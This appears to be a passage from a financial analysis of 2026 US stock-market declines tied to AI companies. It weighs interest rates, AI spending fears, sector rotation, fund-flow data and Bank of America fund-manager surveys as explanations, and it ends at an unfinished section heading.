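Interest rates are a better explanation for the first four days of the worst week than for the last day. Closing figures from Troise and Veiga and from Hedgeweek imply that the S&P 500 lost about 5.1% from Friday, November 13 to Thursday, November 19. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.0%. If investors had been worried only about AI, the Nasdaq Composite should have fallen further than the broader S&P 500.

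The ten-year Treasury yield had risen from 4.84% on November 5 to 5.04% late on November 19. Adding 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate in the $100 example lowers the price by about 5%, roughly what the indexes lost. The match is partly luck, since some of the rise in yields probably came before November 13, while share prices were recovering. According to Remsburg, a strong jobs report had raised the odds of a December rate increase to 82% by November 9. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, later suggested that officials consider an increase of half a percentage point, twice the usual size.

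Investors were mainly selling AI shares on Friday, November 20. The ten-year yield fell to 4.93% that day, which by itself should have helped share prices, but the PHLX chip index lost 10.7%. Corning, which makes optical parts for data centers, fell 10.9%, and the power supplier Bloom Energy fell 15.3%. The cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7%, and the homebuilder Lennar gained 1%. Troise and Veiga write that most stocks outside technology were rising. That is hard to reconcile with losses in ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors, though the Dow fell only 1.9%.

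But Treasury yields are only one part of the discount rate. Investors also require extra return for risk, and they may have demanded more of it for AI shares while they bought government bonds for safety. The VIX reached almost 36 that week. So the fall in yields is evidence against the interest-rate explanation of Friday's losses, but it doesn't show that investors had lowered their profit forecasts.

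Fears about AI spending fit Friday's losses, which were largest among companies that supply data centers. Investors also had a reason for concern, because free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers, according to European Central Bank (ECB) findings cited by Croucher. More of the hyperscalers' spending therefore depended on lenders. But Nvidia's latest results had been strong, and the same ECB review found that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. If investors did revise their profit forecasts, they probably did so for later years, when the big cloud companies might buy fewer chips.

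The midterm result is a more plausible explanation for the fall on November 5 than for the later ones. The big cloud companies lost less than the S&P 500 that day, while their suppliers lost much more. This makes sense if investors expected less construction, which would save the cloud companies money but reduce the chipmakers' sales. But by November 16, investors had known the result for almost two weeks. They may still have been working out what the winners would do, but that is hard to test.

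Huang's departure explains some of Nvidia's losses and much less of other companies' losses. Hedgeweek reports that Nvidia fell 48% from October 6 to November 20, and Troise and Veiga report that it fell more than 25% after the scandal began, so a large part of the decline came before the scandal. On November 20, after reports of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts, AMD and Micron lost about as much as Nvidia. Bad news for Nvidia alone should have helped AMD. Investors may have suspected that Nvidia's accounts overstated demand for AI chips in general, or they may have been selling the whole industry.

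Huang's return on November 23 fits the explanation better. AMD gained only 6.85%, while CoreWeave gained 22% and Micron around 19%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips, so it had more to gain from stability at Nvidia. 凤凰网 adds that investors had wondered how new managers would handle Nvidia's investments in other companies and its guarantees of their debts. But on Tuesday, with Huang still in charge, AI shares dropped again while much of the rest of the market rose, as Choe reports in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026).

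Anthropic's IPO raised a record $119.5 billion on November 19, more than twice what Goldman thought trend-following funds had sold in a month. Investors may have sold other AI shares to pay for it, but disappointment seems more likely to have mattered. Pressure from those sales should have eased once the IPO was over, yet the worst day came immediately afterward and Anthropic's own shares fell 9.1%. According to 凤凰网, investors had hoped the IPO would bring new buyers into the market, and by Tuesday the shares had dropped below their $83 offer price.

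None of the five explains November 25 well. Share prices fell steeply but recovered most of their losses by the close. The day's inflation report had added to worries about interest rates, yet Treasury yields fell and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, gained 0.7%, according to ABC News figures. The outlook for AI profits probably didn't worsen and then improve that much within a few hours, so hurried selling is a better guess.

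The evidence suggests that investors first sold shares in general, probably partly because of interest rates, and then sold AI companies in particular. Funds that sell automatically when prices fall or swing probably made both declines worse. How much each cause contributed is unknown.

### Panic or an overdue repricing

Some investors saw the November falls as a panic. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Croucher, called the week to November 20 a "panic driven sell-off" and said that selling was the wrong move. Louis Navellier, who edits a stock-picking newsletter, had similarly described November 5 as "machine selling, totally irrational". He pointed out that analysts hadn't cut their forecasts. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned on pausing approvals for new data centers, but she had reportedly said that projects with permits could go ahead, which Navellier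 took to cover data centers due to open in 2027 and well into 2028.

These points are reasonable, but they are mostly about the next two years. In the $100 example, the first two years of payments account for only about $7 of the price. The rest depends on what happens later, and investors can learn little about that from a permit granted in 2026. The argument is stronger for chipmakers, whose sales depend heavily on data centers now under construction.

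Others thought the earlier prices had been too high, or at least had relied on borrowing staying cheap. Croucher read the sell-off as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, rather than of the technology itself. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told Troise and Veiga that the idea of unlimited AI spending supporting the stock market was "ending as we speak", but he didn't think the wider rise in share prices since 2022 was over. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners said lower spending would make the boom last longer.

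A repricing isn't necessarily evidence of a bubble. If investors paid $100 for a stock when they required an 8% return and $80 when they required 9%, both prices may have been right. The bubble explanation needs further evidence, such as signs that the profits built into October's prices were never realistic.

The rebound is also inconclusive. US shares recovered just over half of the week's losses on November 23 alone. This may have been the end of a panic, but Huang's return was real news and could have justified some of the gain. By November 30 the S&P 500 was about 6% below its record, according to the Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The Composite had made up only about a third of its fall by December 4. In Coval and Stafford's study, prices took a year or more to recover from forced selling, so a few weeks of trading can't rule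 out forced selling here.

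## Rotation out of technology into other sectors

On many of the days when AI shares fell in 2026, most other shares rose. Commentators call this sector rotation, and some take it as a sign that investors are leaving an overpriced AI boom. The pattern helps narrow down the cause of a fall, since bank and drugmaker shares wouldn't usually rise during a scare that affects all companies. But technology shares can also lag because oil prices have risen or, as in February 2026, because investors think AI works too well.

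### Four ways to measure rotation

Imagine an index of 500 companies. Seventy of them are technology companies, which together make up 35% of the index's market value, about the same as technology's weight in the S&P 500. One day every technology share falls 3% and every other share rises 1%. The index return is

0.35 × (−3%) + 0.65 × 1% = −0.4%

Anyone who looked only at the index would think it had been a quiet day. Four other measures show more:

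- **Relative sector return** is a sector's return minus the index's. Technology trails the index by 2.6 percentage points here. It trails the other shares by 4 points, which is a fairer comparison because technology is itself a third of the index.
- **An equal-weighted index** gives every company the same weight, however large it is. It rises 0.44% in this example, because 430 of the 500 shares went up.
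- **Value against growth** compares shares that are cheap relative to profits or assets with shares of companies that investors expect to grow fast. If technology made up 60% of a growth index and 10% of a value index, growth would fall 1.4% and value would rise 0.6%.
- **Market breadth** is the share of stocks that are rising, which is 86% here.

July 2026 came close to this example. Technology lost 3.0%, the S&P 500 lost 0.1% and its equal-weighted version gained 1.0%, according to S&P Global's review of the month, *2026 年 7 月の米国株式市場の振り返り* (2026). The equal-weighted index was also ahead for the year to date, gaining 13.3% against 10.1% for the S&P 500 and 3.0% for the 50 largest companies.

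None of the four measures isolates AI. An equal-weighted index gives more weight to smaller companies and to companies outside technology, so it can outperform when investors merely prefer smaller companies. Breadth doesn't measure the size of each move. Value indexes hold many oil companies and banks, whose shares respond to oil prices and interest rates.

### What "money moved out of tech" means

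On October 20, 2026, the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.95%, the S&P 500 rose 0.22% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.02%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 closes up 0.2% as money rotates from tech into value* (2026) said that money had "moved out of tech and into old-economy names". S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, similarly said that in December 2025 "most of the money stayed in the equity markets".

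"Rotation out of technology" is loose language, because every sale of shares has a buyer. Suppose an investor sells $10,000 of Nvidia shares and spends the proceeds on Walmart shares. The buyer of the Nvidia shares has paid $10,000, and the seller of the Walmart shares has received $10,000. Investors as a group hold the same shares and the same amount of cash as before.

Prices can also change with almost no trading. If bad news arrives overnight and everyone agrees that a $4 trillion company is worth 3% less, its shares will open 3% lower. Its owners will have lost $120 billion, but that money will not have gone to anyone else or into other stocks such as Walmart.

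One group of investors can still move from technology to other shares if another group makes the opposite trades. For example, Goldman Sachs data showed hedge funds cutting their holdings of software companies in early 2026, so other investors must have increased theirs. The shares fell because buyers would only take them at lower prices. Investors do pay cash to a company when it sells new shares, and they receive cash when it pays dividends or buys shares back. Index returns don't show any of these movements, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as records of cash entering and leaving funds.

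Sometimes even share prices don't support a claim of rotation. On July 1, when chip shares fell steeply, a fund manager quoted by Prior said that the "blue boring names" of the Dow were attracting money that investors had taken out of technology, but the Dow ended the day flat.

### Why the technology sector is not the AI sector

The Global Industry Classification Standard sorts S&P 500 companies into 11 sectors by their main business. Alphabet and Meta are in communication services, alongside telephone companies and film studios, and Amazon is in consumer discretionary, with carmakers and restaurants.

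A fall in AI shares can therefore look like a gain for other industries. In the week to November 6, at least some of the apparent rotation out of technology was between AI companies. The S&P 500 lost 2.68% that week, while consumer discretionary gained 2.81% and communication services gained 2.31%, according to *Beneath the Index* in the newsletter Der Stieg (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are among the largest companies in those two sectors, and on the worst day of the week they fell much less than the chipmakers they buy from.

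The same thing happened in the week to December 4. Der Stieg reports that technology took 31 points off the S&P 500 and that the index fell by less than half a point over the week, so the other ten sectors must have added almost 31. Alphabet's two share classes contributed 12 of those points. Returns varied more within the technology sector than between sectors. Micron rose 12% and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks 27%, while Microsoft and Nvidia each fell about 8%.

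AI also affects sectors that sound unrelated to it. Yardeni (2026), in *US SECTORS CALL*, compared sector prices on August 3 and November 20. Technology fell 15.2% between those dates and communication services fell 19.7%. Industrial companies, which commentators often describe as a refuge from technology, fell 14.7%, probably in part because the sector includes makers of power equipment for data centers, such as GE Vernova.

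### The main episodes of 2026

The table compares technology with the S&P 500 in the main episodes of 2026. It also includes the week of November 16 to 20, when almost everything fell. The first row uses an index of software companies, and the October 20 row uses the Nasdaq Composite.

| Period | Technology | S&P 500 | Difference, percentage points | Best-performing sectors or index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
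| January 1 to February 6 | Down more than 20% | About flat | More than −20 | Staples, energy and industrials did better |
| July | −3.0% | −0.1% | −2.9 | Energy +12.0%, financials +6.2% |
| October 20 | −0.02% | +0.22% | −0.2 | Dow +0.95% |
| November 16 to 20 | −12.2% | −8.6% | −3.6 | Staples −1.9%, utilities −3.1% |
| November 30 to December 4 | −1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 | Industrials +3.3%, energy +2.0% |
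| December 4 alone | −3.8% | −1.5% | −2.3 | Health care +1.6%, real estate +1.1% |

### The software sell-off

The largest gap in the table opened because investors feared that AI would succeed. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. On January 30 it added 11 plug-ins for particular jobs, including one for legal tasks. Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) names the legal plug-in as the trigger for the sell-off that followed.

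Most software companies charge customers for each employee who uses a program. If AI agents let ten people do the work of a hundred, a customer can keep the same program and cancel 90% of its licenses. A customer might also use AI to write a replacement for the program. Fortune (2026) traced the idea that customers could replace their software to executives of the software company Palantir, who had told investors that AI was becoming good enough to make many business programs irrelevant.

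The S&P 500's software and services index fell nearly 4% on Tuesday, February 3, and another 0.73% on Wednesday (Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*, 2026). On Thursday it fell 4.6%, its seventh daily loss in a row, bringing its loss in market value since January 28 to about $1 trillion. Singh and Ahmed report that ServiceNow fell 7.6% that day and Salesforce 4.7%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 5.6% even though it had just raised its dividend and reported results close to expectations. Its stock had already had its worst day on record earlier that week.

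The sell-off also hit asset managers that had lent to software companies. Indian software exporters fell too, and their index had its worst day in nearly six years.

J.P. Morgan put the longer decline in software stocks at 34% over 12 months and about $2 trillion from the peak, in a note quoted in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards writes that the $2 trillion disappeared in one week, but the bank's figure covers the whole fall from the peak. Software's weight in the S&P 500 dropped from 12.0% to 8.4%. If an industry with a 12% weight loses a third of its value, the index loses about 4% unless gains in other shares offset it. Other shares did rise enough to offset the loss, and the S&P 500 closed just below its record on February 9.

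Investors had reasons besides AI to sell software stocks. Struta (2026) points out that software companies had been growing more slowly since the pandemic, when annual growth of 30% was common, and that they were paying staff with ever more new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders. Investors had tolerated both problems while the business looked safe.

Many analysts thought the selling had gone too far. J.P. Morgan argued that long contracts and the cost of switching would protect software companies over the next three to six months, and the fund manager Paul Wick told Struta he saw no sign of large companies replacing their software suppliers with AI-written programs. But Ben Snider, Goldman Sachs' chief US equity strategist, told Singh and Ahmed that good near-term results often couldn't rule out the long-term risk.

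Shares in the big cloud companies were under pressure at the same time for almost the opposite reason. Singh reports in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption* that Alphabet had just announced it would nearly double its capital expenditure, which raised doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, called this a paradox. If AI is good enough to replace most software, the companies renting out AI chips should be making a lot of money, and if it isn't, the software companies should be fine. Dubach (2026) concludes of the two fears in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that "both cannot be true".

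Software and cloud shares can both fall without contradiction. Suppose a software company and a cloud company are each worth $100 while investors expect AI to be moderately useful. Investors then decide that a moderate outcome is unlikely and that two others are equally likely. Either AI replaces a lot of software and the software company is worth $60, or the data centers prove wasteful and the cloud company is worth $60. If the other company stays at $100 in each case, both are now worth $80, a fall of 20%. AI could also replace a lot of software while competition keeps AI prices low, in which case customers would get most of the benefit.

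Most of the February losses are not evidence of an AI bubble. Investors who sold Salesforce because they expected AI agents to replace it were betting that the technology would succeed. Their selling might show that software shares had been too expensive, but it is little help in judging whether Nvidia's shares were.

### July

In July, investors moved out of chipmakers and cloud companies. The investment consultant NEPC (2026) reports that the Russell 1000 Value index gained 3.8% while the Russell 1000 Growth index lost 4.8%. The gap of 8.6 percentage points was the widest in more than 25 years. The shift had begun in June, when value gained 2.3% and growth lost 2.7%.

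The stocks that had risen most earlier in the year fell furthest. Aptus Capital Advisors' *The Market in Pictures, July 24* (2026) cites figures showing that the 100 best-performing stocks of the first half had lost an average of 13.2% so far that month. S&P Global's Pure Growth index, which holds only the shares with the strongest growth characteristics, lost 12.4% over the whole month. Yet the VIX, which measures expected volatility in the S&P 500, ended July at a calm 15.99, even though a related index of how differently investors expect individual shares to perform had set a record during the month. Gains and losses were largely canceling out within the S&P 500.

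Doubts about AI spending were one cause, but S&P Global also mentions rising bond yields, which hurt fast-growing companies most, and renewed tension in the Middle East. Oil rose almost 20%, so energy shares would probably have done well whatever investors thought of AI. The gains didn't extend to smaller companies, which investors tend to buy when they expect a stronger economy; the S&P SmallCap 600 lost 1.9%.

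### The autumn, and the week when everything fell

The rotation on October 20 was slight. Other shares rose, but the Nasdaq Composite hardly moved. The comparison with the Dow is also crude, because the Dow weights companies by share price, so a $500 share counts ten times as much as a $50 one regardless of what the companies are worth. The following week gave better evidence of rotation. The S&P 500 lost 0.57% as several large technology companies reported disappointing results, while health care gained 3.16% and industrials 2.04%, by Der Stieg's figures. But more than half of health care's contribution to the index came from one drugmaker, Eli Lilly.

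On November 13, the Dow rose 0.09% while the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.91%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Drags* (2026) called this a "rotation signal worth paying attention to". All 11 sectors fell the following week, so an investor who responded by moving from technology into other sectors would have lost money almost anywhere.

Der Stieg calculates that the S&P 500 would have lost 6.6% that week without its technology companies. The equal-weighted index also lost 6.6%. Technology lost 12.2% and accounted for about half of the S&P 500's total fall. Shares in makers of everyday goods fell too, but by ten percentage points less than technology. Relative returns alone can therefore make general selling look like a large rotation. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs to know whether the other sectors rose. If they fell too, worries about AI are probably not the whole explanation.

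In early December, the leading sector changed from day to day. Technology gained 2.3% on December 1 and health care lost 1.4% (24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are higher; Technology leads, Health Care lags*, 2026). By the next morning, health care was up 2.0% and technology was down 1.6%. On December 4, technology lost 3.8% and health care gained 1.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). Technology lost only 1.2% over the whole week, so a single day's rotation is very weak evidence of a sustained move out of the sector.

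### Which sectors gain

The sectors that gain offer some clue to what investors expect. Cyclical companies, such as manufacturers and banks, do well when the economy is strong. Defensive companies, such as drugmakers, food producers and utilities, sell things people need even in a recession.

Commentators disagreed about what caused a rotation that began in November 2025. Value shares gained 2.7% that month and growth shares lost 1.8%, which NEPC (2025) attributed to worries about high valuations and AI spending. BNY's *A Cyclical Rotation?* instead attributes the shift to hopes for faster economic growth, and notes that cyclical shares later gained 11.8% while big technology companies lost ground. If BNY was right, technology shares lagged because investors saw better opportunities elsewhere, and the shares were not necessarily overpriced.

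The autumn of 2026 is harder to explain that way. Health care (up 9.2%), staples (8.6%) and energy (2.8%) were the only sectors higher on November 20 than on August 3. Health care and staples are defensive sectors, which suggests caution more than optimism. Headlines about rotation can be misleading. On the morning of December 2, 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Opens Flat as Money Rotates From Tech Into Cyclicals* (2026) described a move into companies that depend on economic growth, but an hour after the market opened, two of the three leading sectors were health care and utilities.

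### The rotation of 2000

The best-known rotation out of technology came when the dot-com boom ended. The Nasdaq Composite lost 39% in 2000. The Russell 1000 Growth index lost 22%, while the Russell 1000 Value index returned 7% including dividends. The utilities, health care and financial sectors each gained more than 20%. Many of the shares that rose had lagged during the boom and were cheap relative to their profits.

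That pattern supports the view that overpricing was concentrated in technology, since a general rise in the return investors require should have hurt value shares as well. But value shares then lost about 6% in 2001, when the US economy was in recession, and about 16% in 2002.

The timing was also difficult. The brokerage firm Wellington Shields (2026) recalls funds that in 1999 bought old-economy companies such as Philip Morris and bet against dot-com shares. The funds were right about which shares were overpriced, but at first they lost money on both positions.

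In July 2026, value shares rose while growth shares fell, which made the month resemble 2000 more closely than the following November did. NEPC found only four months in which value had beaten growth by more, all of them around 1999 to 2001. Because those four months come from one boom and bust, they are little more than a single case, and a value lead that appears during a crash comes too late to warn of it.

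### Whether rotation predicts returns

*Do Industries Explain Momentum?* (Moskowitz and Grinblatt, 1999) found that US industries that had recently beaten the others tended to keep doing so over the following months. An industry that has started to lag is therefore somewhat more likely to go on lagging. The finding is an average over several decades and many industries, and it concerns relative returns, so it doesn't imply that a lagging industry will crash.

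Evidence that industries predict the whole market is weaker. *Do Industries Lead Stock Markets?* (Hong, Torous and Valkanov, 2007) studied 34 US industries from 1946 to 2002 and found that more than a third, including retail, metals and petroleum, helped predict the market a month ahead. It suggested that investors are slow to notice what news about one industry means for the rest of the economy. Tse (2015) repeated the study with newer data and 48 industries and found that at most seven had predictive power, while chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% significance threshold.

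Investors also rotate on purpose, buying the sectors that usually do well at each stage of the business cycle. *Sector Rotation over Business Cycles* (Stangl, Jacobsen and Visaltanachoti, 2009) found that even an investor who had known the date of every US recession and recovery from 1948 to 2007 would have beaten the market by at most 2.3 percentage points a year, before trading costs.

These studies don't test the claim that a shift out of a boom's leading sector predicts a collapse, and the July 2026 rotation isn't clear evidence for or against it. On October 6 the rotation looked like a false alarm, because the Nasdaq 100 was at a record high. But an investor who had moved from technology to health care on August 3 would have gained 9.2% by November 20 instead of losing 15.2%.

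## Fund flows, investor surveys and professional positions

Fund-flow figures partly show which investors sold technology shares and which bought them, information that share prices can't provide. Surveys and regulatory filings give some idea of what professional investors are doing. In 2026, investors put record sums into technology funds in early summer and were still adding money after the first big fall in November. Their heaviest withdrawals of the autumn came in the week of the market's low.

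### How analysts calculate a flow

A fund's assets change when investors add or withdraw money and when its holdings gain or lose value. To find the flow, analysts remove the second effect:

flow = assets at the end − assets at the start × (1 + return)

Suppose a technology fund starts a month with $10 billion, loses 8% on its shares and ends with $9.5 billion. Without deposits or withdrawals it would have ended with $9.2 billion, so investors added a net $0.3 billion. The fund shrank by 5% even though money was coming in.

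Flows are easier to count directly for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on a stock exchange. When demand for an ETF is strong, trading firms deliver a basket of stocks to the fund and receive new ETF shares in return. The value of those new shares is the inflow. If one investor buys existing ETF shares from another, there is no flow.

Two companies compile most of the weekly figures in the news. EPFR supplies the ones Bank of America publishes, and LSEG Lipper supplies the ones Reuters reports. They cover different funds and classify them differently, so their results can differ widely, even on whether money entered or left a category. For the week to July 1, 2026, Benzinga's *Tech Is Winning Wall Street's Cash* gives Bank of America figures of $14.3 billion flowing into US technology funds and $17.2 billion leaving US equity funds. Lipper's figures for that week, in Reuters'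 *US equity funds draw inflows as tech buying resumes* (2026), show $3.42 billion flowing into US technology funds and $1.03 billion flowing into US equity funds.

Both also miss a lot of buying and selling:

- Many people and institutions own shares directly.
- Pension funds often hire a manager to run a separate account, which may not appear in fund data.
- Futures and options let investors bet on share prices without buying a fund or a share.
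- Broad index funds hold AI stocks, but they don't count as technology funds.

The last omission is probably the most important for AI. AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500 in October 2026 by Bianco's broad count, so $10 billion paid into a fund tracking that index puts nearly $4.9 billion into them. *1192亿美元！本周美股吸引创纪录资金，投资者涌向科技股* (董, 2026) reports that US equity funds took in a record $119.2 billion in the week to June 17, and technology funds a record $19.2 billion. If even half of the $119.2 billion went into S&P 500 funds, about $29 billion went into AI-related companies through those funds, more than technology funds received.

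### Technology-fund flows in 2026

The table shows weekly flows for technology funds. Lipper publishes separate figures for US and global funds. A blank means no comparable figure is available.

| Week ending | EPFR, $ billion | Lipper, $ billion | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | +19.2 | +21.5 (global) | Two weeks after a Nasdaq 100 high |
| June 24 | −9.3 | −17.8 (global) | Technology shares weak |
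| July 1 | +14.3 | +3.4 (US) | Chip index down 6.3% on the last day |
| July 8 | +18.8 | | Chip shares fell again on July 2 |
| July 15 | +15.5 | | Two weeks before the July correction's low |
| July 22 | +4.0 | | One week before that low |
| September 23 | | +5.3 (global) | Two weeks before the October record |
| October 28 | | +4.5 (US) | One day before Alphabet fell 13% |
| November 11 | | +2.6 (global) | Week began with the November 5 sell-off |
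| November 25 | | −9.3 (US) | Included the autumn's lowest close |

The $14.3 billion inflow of early July was the second-largest on record until the following week's $18.8 billion (Newsquawk, 2026). Technology funds took in a record $52.8 billion over the four weeks to July 22 (卜, *聪明钱现在都在往哪跑？*). Technology shares fell that month, so fund investors were buying into a decline. At first they were right to, as the Nasdaq 100 had reached a new record by October 6. Anyone who had read the July inflows as a sign that the boom was ending would have been more than two months early.

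Flows also differed within the sector. Brandt and Longbottom (2026), in *Investors tune out intensifying US-Iran conflict*, report that in mid-July semiconductor funds had their third-largest inflow ever, while investors withdrew money from data-center and software funds. Annual projections were also unstable. At the start of July, Bank of America's data put technology funds on pace for $152 billion of inflows in 2026. By August 11, the bank's data put them on pace for $216 billion, according to 中财网's *科技股仍获资金青睐 今年流入料达2160亿美元* (2026).

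One week's ETF flows from about that time look badly timed in hindsight. *Massive Kapitalrotation* (Werther, 2026) gives the flows for a family of 11 funds that each track one S&P 500 sector. Investors added $703 million to the technology fund and withdrew $790 million from the health care fund, the largest withdrawal from any of the funds. By November 20, technology shares were well down and health care shares were up.

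Investors withdrew more from US equity funds in the week to September 9 than in any week since. Share prices peaked four weeks later, so the withdrawals could be read as a warning, but investors soon returned. KSL's *Global equity funds snap two-week outflow as AI optimism returns* (2026) reports that in late September technology funds had their largest weekly inflow since July.

October's withdrawals came from broad US funds rather than technology funds. In the week to October 28, investors took $6.65 billion out of US equity funds but put $4.54 billion into technology funds, just before the steep falls in Alphabet's and Intel's shares. Reuters' *Investors pull money from US equity funds ahead of earnings reports* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to caution before the big cloud companies published their results.

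Investors were still putting money into technology and European equity funds when the November falls began. Reuters' *Demand for European funds boosts global equity fund inflows to seven-week high* (2026) reports that global technology funds took in $2.62 billion in the week to November 11, and European equity funds took in $35.13 billion, their most since June 2021. Two weeks later, in the week to November 25, investors withdrew $30.57 billion from US equity funds, including $9.27 billion from technology funds, according to Lipper figures in Faisal's *Investors Yanked $30.6 Billion From US Stock Funds* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 had its lowest close on the second day of that week and rose more than 6% on the third, so the weekly figures can't show how many investors sold before the low and how many after it.

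Global equity funds were gaining money again by December 2. They took in $17.14 billion that week, but European funds accounted for 68% of it, according to 观点网's *全球股票基金单周净申购171.4亿美元 欧洲基金贡献约68%* (2026). US ETFs took in more than $205.5 billion in November, according to Paoli's *ETFs Felt the Sting of Nvidia's Volatility in November* (2026), so American investors did not leave funds altogether that month. That figure includes bond ETFs, and some of the money may have come from mutual funds, which investors have been leaving for years.

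Technology-fund flows therefore didn't lead the autumn decline. They stayed positive into its early stages and turned sharply negative around its low. In July they had moved in the opposite direction to prices. Studies of daily data have found a closer link between flows and prices than appears in these weekly figures. Edelen and Warner (2001), in *Aggregate Price Effects of Institutional Trading*, found that money tended to enter US equity funds on days when the market rose and on the day after.

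### What heavy inflows have meant in the past

Frazzini and Lamont (2008), in *Dumb Money*, used flows into US mutual funds from 1980 to 2003 to identify the stocks that fund investors favored. For each stock, they compared the amount that funds held with the amount they would have held if every fund had attracted new money in proportion to its size. In 1999, for example, investors put $37 billion into Janus funds and $16 billion into Fidelity funds, although Fidelity was about three times as large. Because the Janus funds owned many technology shares, investors who chose them were also putting money into technology.

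Frazzini and Lamont found that stocks investors had favored over the previous three years went on to do worse than those they had avoided. They estimated that moving money between funds cost investors roughly 1% a year. Over about three months, however, heavily bought stocks did slightly better, if anything. Applied to 2026, these findings suggest that technology shares may do worse than others over the next few years, but they give no reason to expect a crash within weeks.

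Applying the study to 2026 raises two problems. The favored stocks were mostly growth stocks, which tended to do worse than value stocks in that period anyway, so the flows may have added little information. The money in the study also came largely from households saving through mutual funds. But technology funds in 2026 gained $19.2 billion, lost $9.3 billion and gained $14.3 billion in three consecutive weeks, which looks more like short-term trading.

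Flows might also move prices directly. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that few investors are ready to sell shares when others move money into them from bonds. For example, a fund that must keep 80% of its money in shares can't sell many of them just because they have become expensive. Gabaix and Koijen estimated the effect from quarterly US data for 1993 to 2018 on the holdings of groups such as households, pension funds and mutual funds. They looked for purchases by one group that the behavior of the other groups didn't explain, and compared these with price changes. By their estimate, moving $1 into shares raises the market's total value by about $5, compared with a few cents under standard models.

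If they are right, a wave of enthusiasm could lift prices far above fundamental value without any news about profits. But even if each dollar withdrawn reduced market value by five dollars, the $30.57 billion in recorded fund withdrawals would explain only about $153 billion of the November decline. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost roughly $2.3 trillion on November 5 alone. Selling that fund-flow data don't capture could have mattered far more. Hedgeweek reported an estimate that volatility-control funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November, which would imply a $2 trillion fall in market value at the same ratio. This calculation is only a rough guide, because other investors may have been moving money into shares at the same time.

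The $5 estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the unexplained purchases had nothing to do with news about the economy or profits, which is hard to check. It also describes money entering or leaving the whole stock market. Studies of investors switching from one stock to another usually find a smaller effect, closer to $1 for each $1, so the larger figure shouldn't be applied to a switch from health care into technology.

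### The Bank of America fund manager survey

Every month Bank of America asks professional investors around the world what they own and what worries them. The November 2026 survey had 169 participants managing $461 billion (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). News reports often misread three of the survey's measures.

**Net overweight** is the percentage of managers who hold more of something than their benchmark does, minus the percentage who hold less. If 40% hold more technology shares than their benchmark and 28% hold fewer, managers are a net 12% overweight in technology. The figure doesn't measure how much of their portfolios is in technology or how far their holdings exceed the benchmark.

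**The top tail risk** is the unlikely event that a manager thinks would do the most damage. In November 2026, 34% of managers chose an AI bubble. They didn't necessarily believe one existed, and some of the other 66% may have believed it but worried more about something else. Bank of America has at times asked about a bubble directly. In October 2025, 54% of managers said AI stocks were in one. A year later, when asked about 2027, 45% expected an AI bubble and 42% didn't, according to 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026).

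**The most crowded trade** is the position that managers think too many investors hold. If they are right, prices could fall fast when the holders all try to sell at once.

| Survey | AI bubble as top tail risk | Most crowded trade | Cash, % of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33% | Gold | 3.8 |
| November 2025 | 45% | Seven largest US technology companies | 3.7 |
| December 2025 | 38% | Seven largest US technology companies | 3.3 |
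| October 2026 | 23% | Semiconductor shares | 3.9 |
| November 2026 | 34% | Semiconductor shares | 3.6 |

Fund managers were badly positioned for the autumn of 2026. They answered the October survey between October 2 and 8, as the Nasdaq 100 was setting its record. A net 37% were overweight technology, the most since August 2020, and they were more worried about rising bond yields than about an AI bubble. By November they had reduced the net overweight to 12%, the largest monthly cut since June 2006. Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that managers named an AI bubble as the top risk for the first time since the summer. A record 38% said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

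The shares that fell furthest were those that fund managers had named as the most crowded trade, but the survey answers were a poor guide to when they would fall. In July, 80% of managers named semiconductors, the highest figure for any trade in the survey's history. Semiconductors had already topped the list for several months, and the Nasdaq 100 set another record before the worst losses came.

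Bank of America's strategists also treat extreme answers as a reason to bet against the managers giving them. On November 17 they wrote that there was too little fear to justify buying, partly because managers held so little cash. The S&P 500 lost more than 5% over the next three days. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the strategists remained cautious.

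That was good timing, but the longer record is weaker. The bank combines fund flows, survey answers and market data into its Bull & Bear Indicator, which signals a sell when it rises above 8. Newsquawk's *BofA weekly flow data shows USD 20.8bln into bonds* (2026) reports 17 such signals from 2002 to June 2026. Global shares fell over the next two to three months in about 60% of cases, with an average loss of 2% to 3%. If shares fall in 40% of all two-to-three-month periods (a figure chosen for illustration), signals issued at random would do at least this well about one time in eleven.

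*The bulls are too bullish* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the indicator gave one of these signals in December 2025. Three months later the Nasdaq 100 was in a correction. This is not clear evidence that the signal worked, because the index had fallen partly due to a war with Iran, which high optimism among fund managers could hardly have predicted.

### Why optimism tends to follow prices

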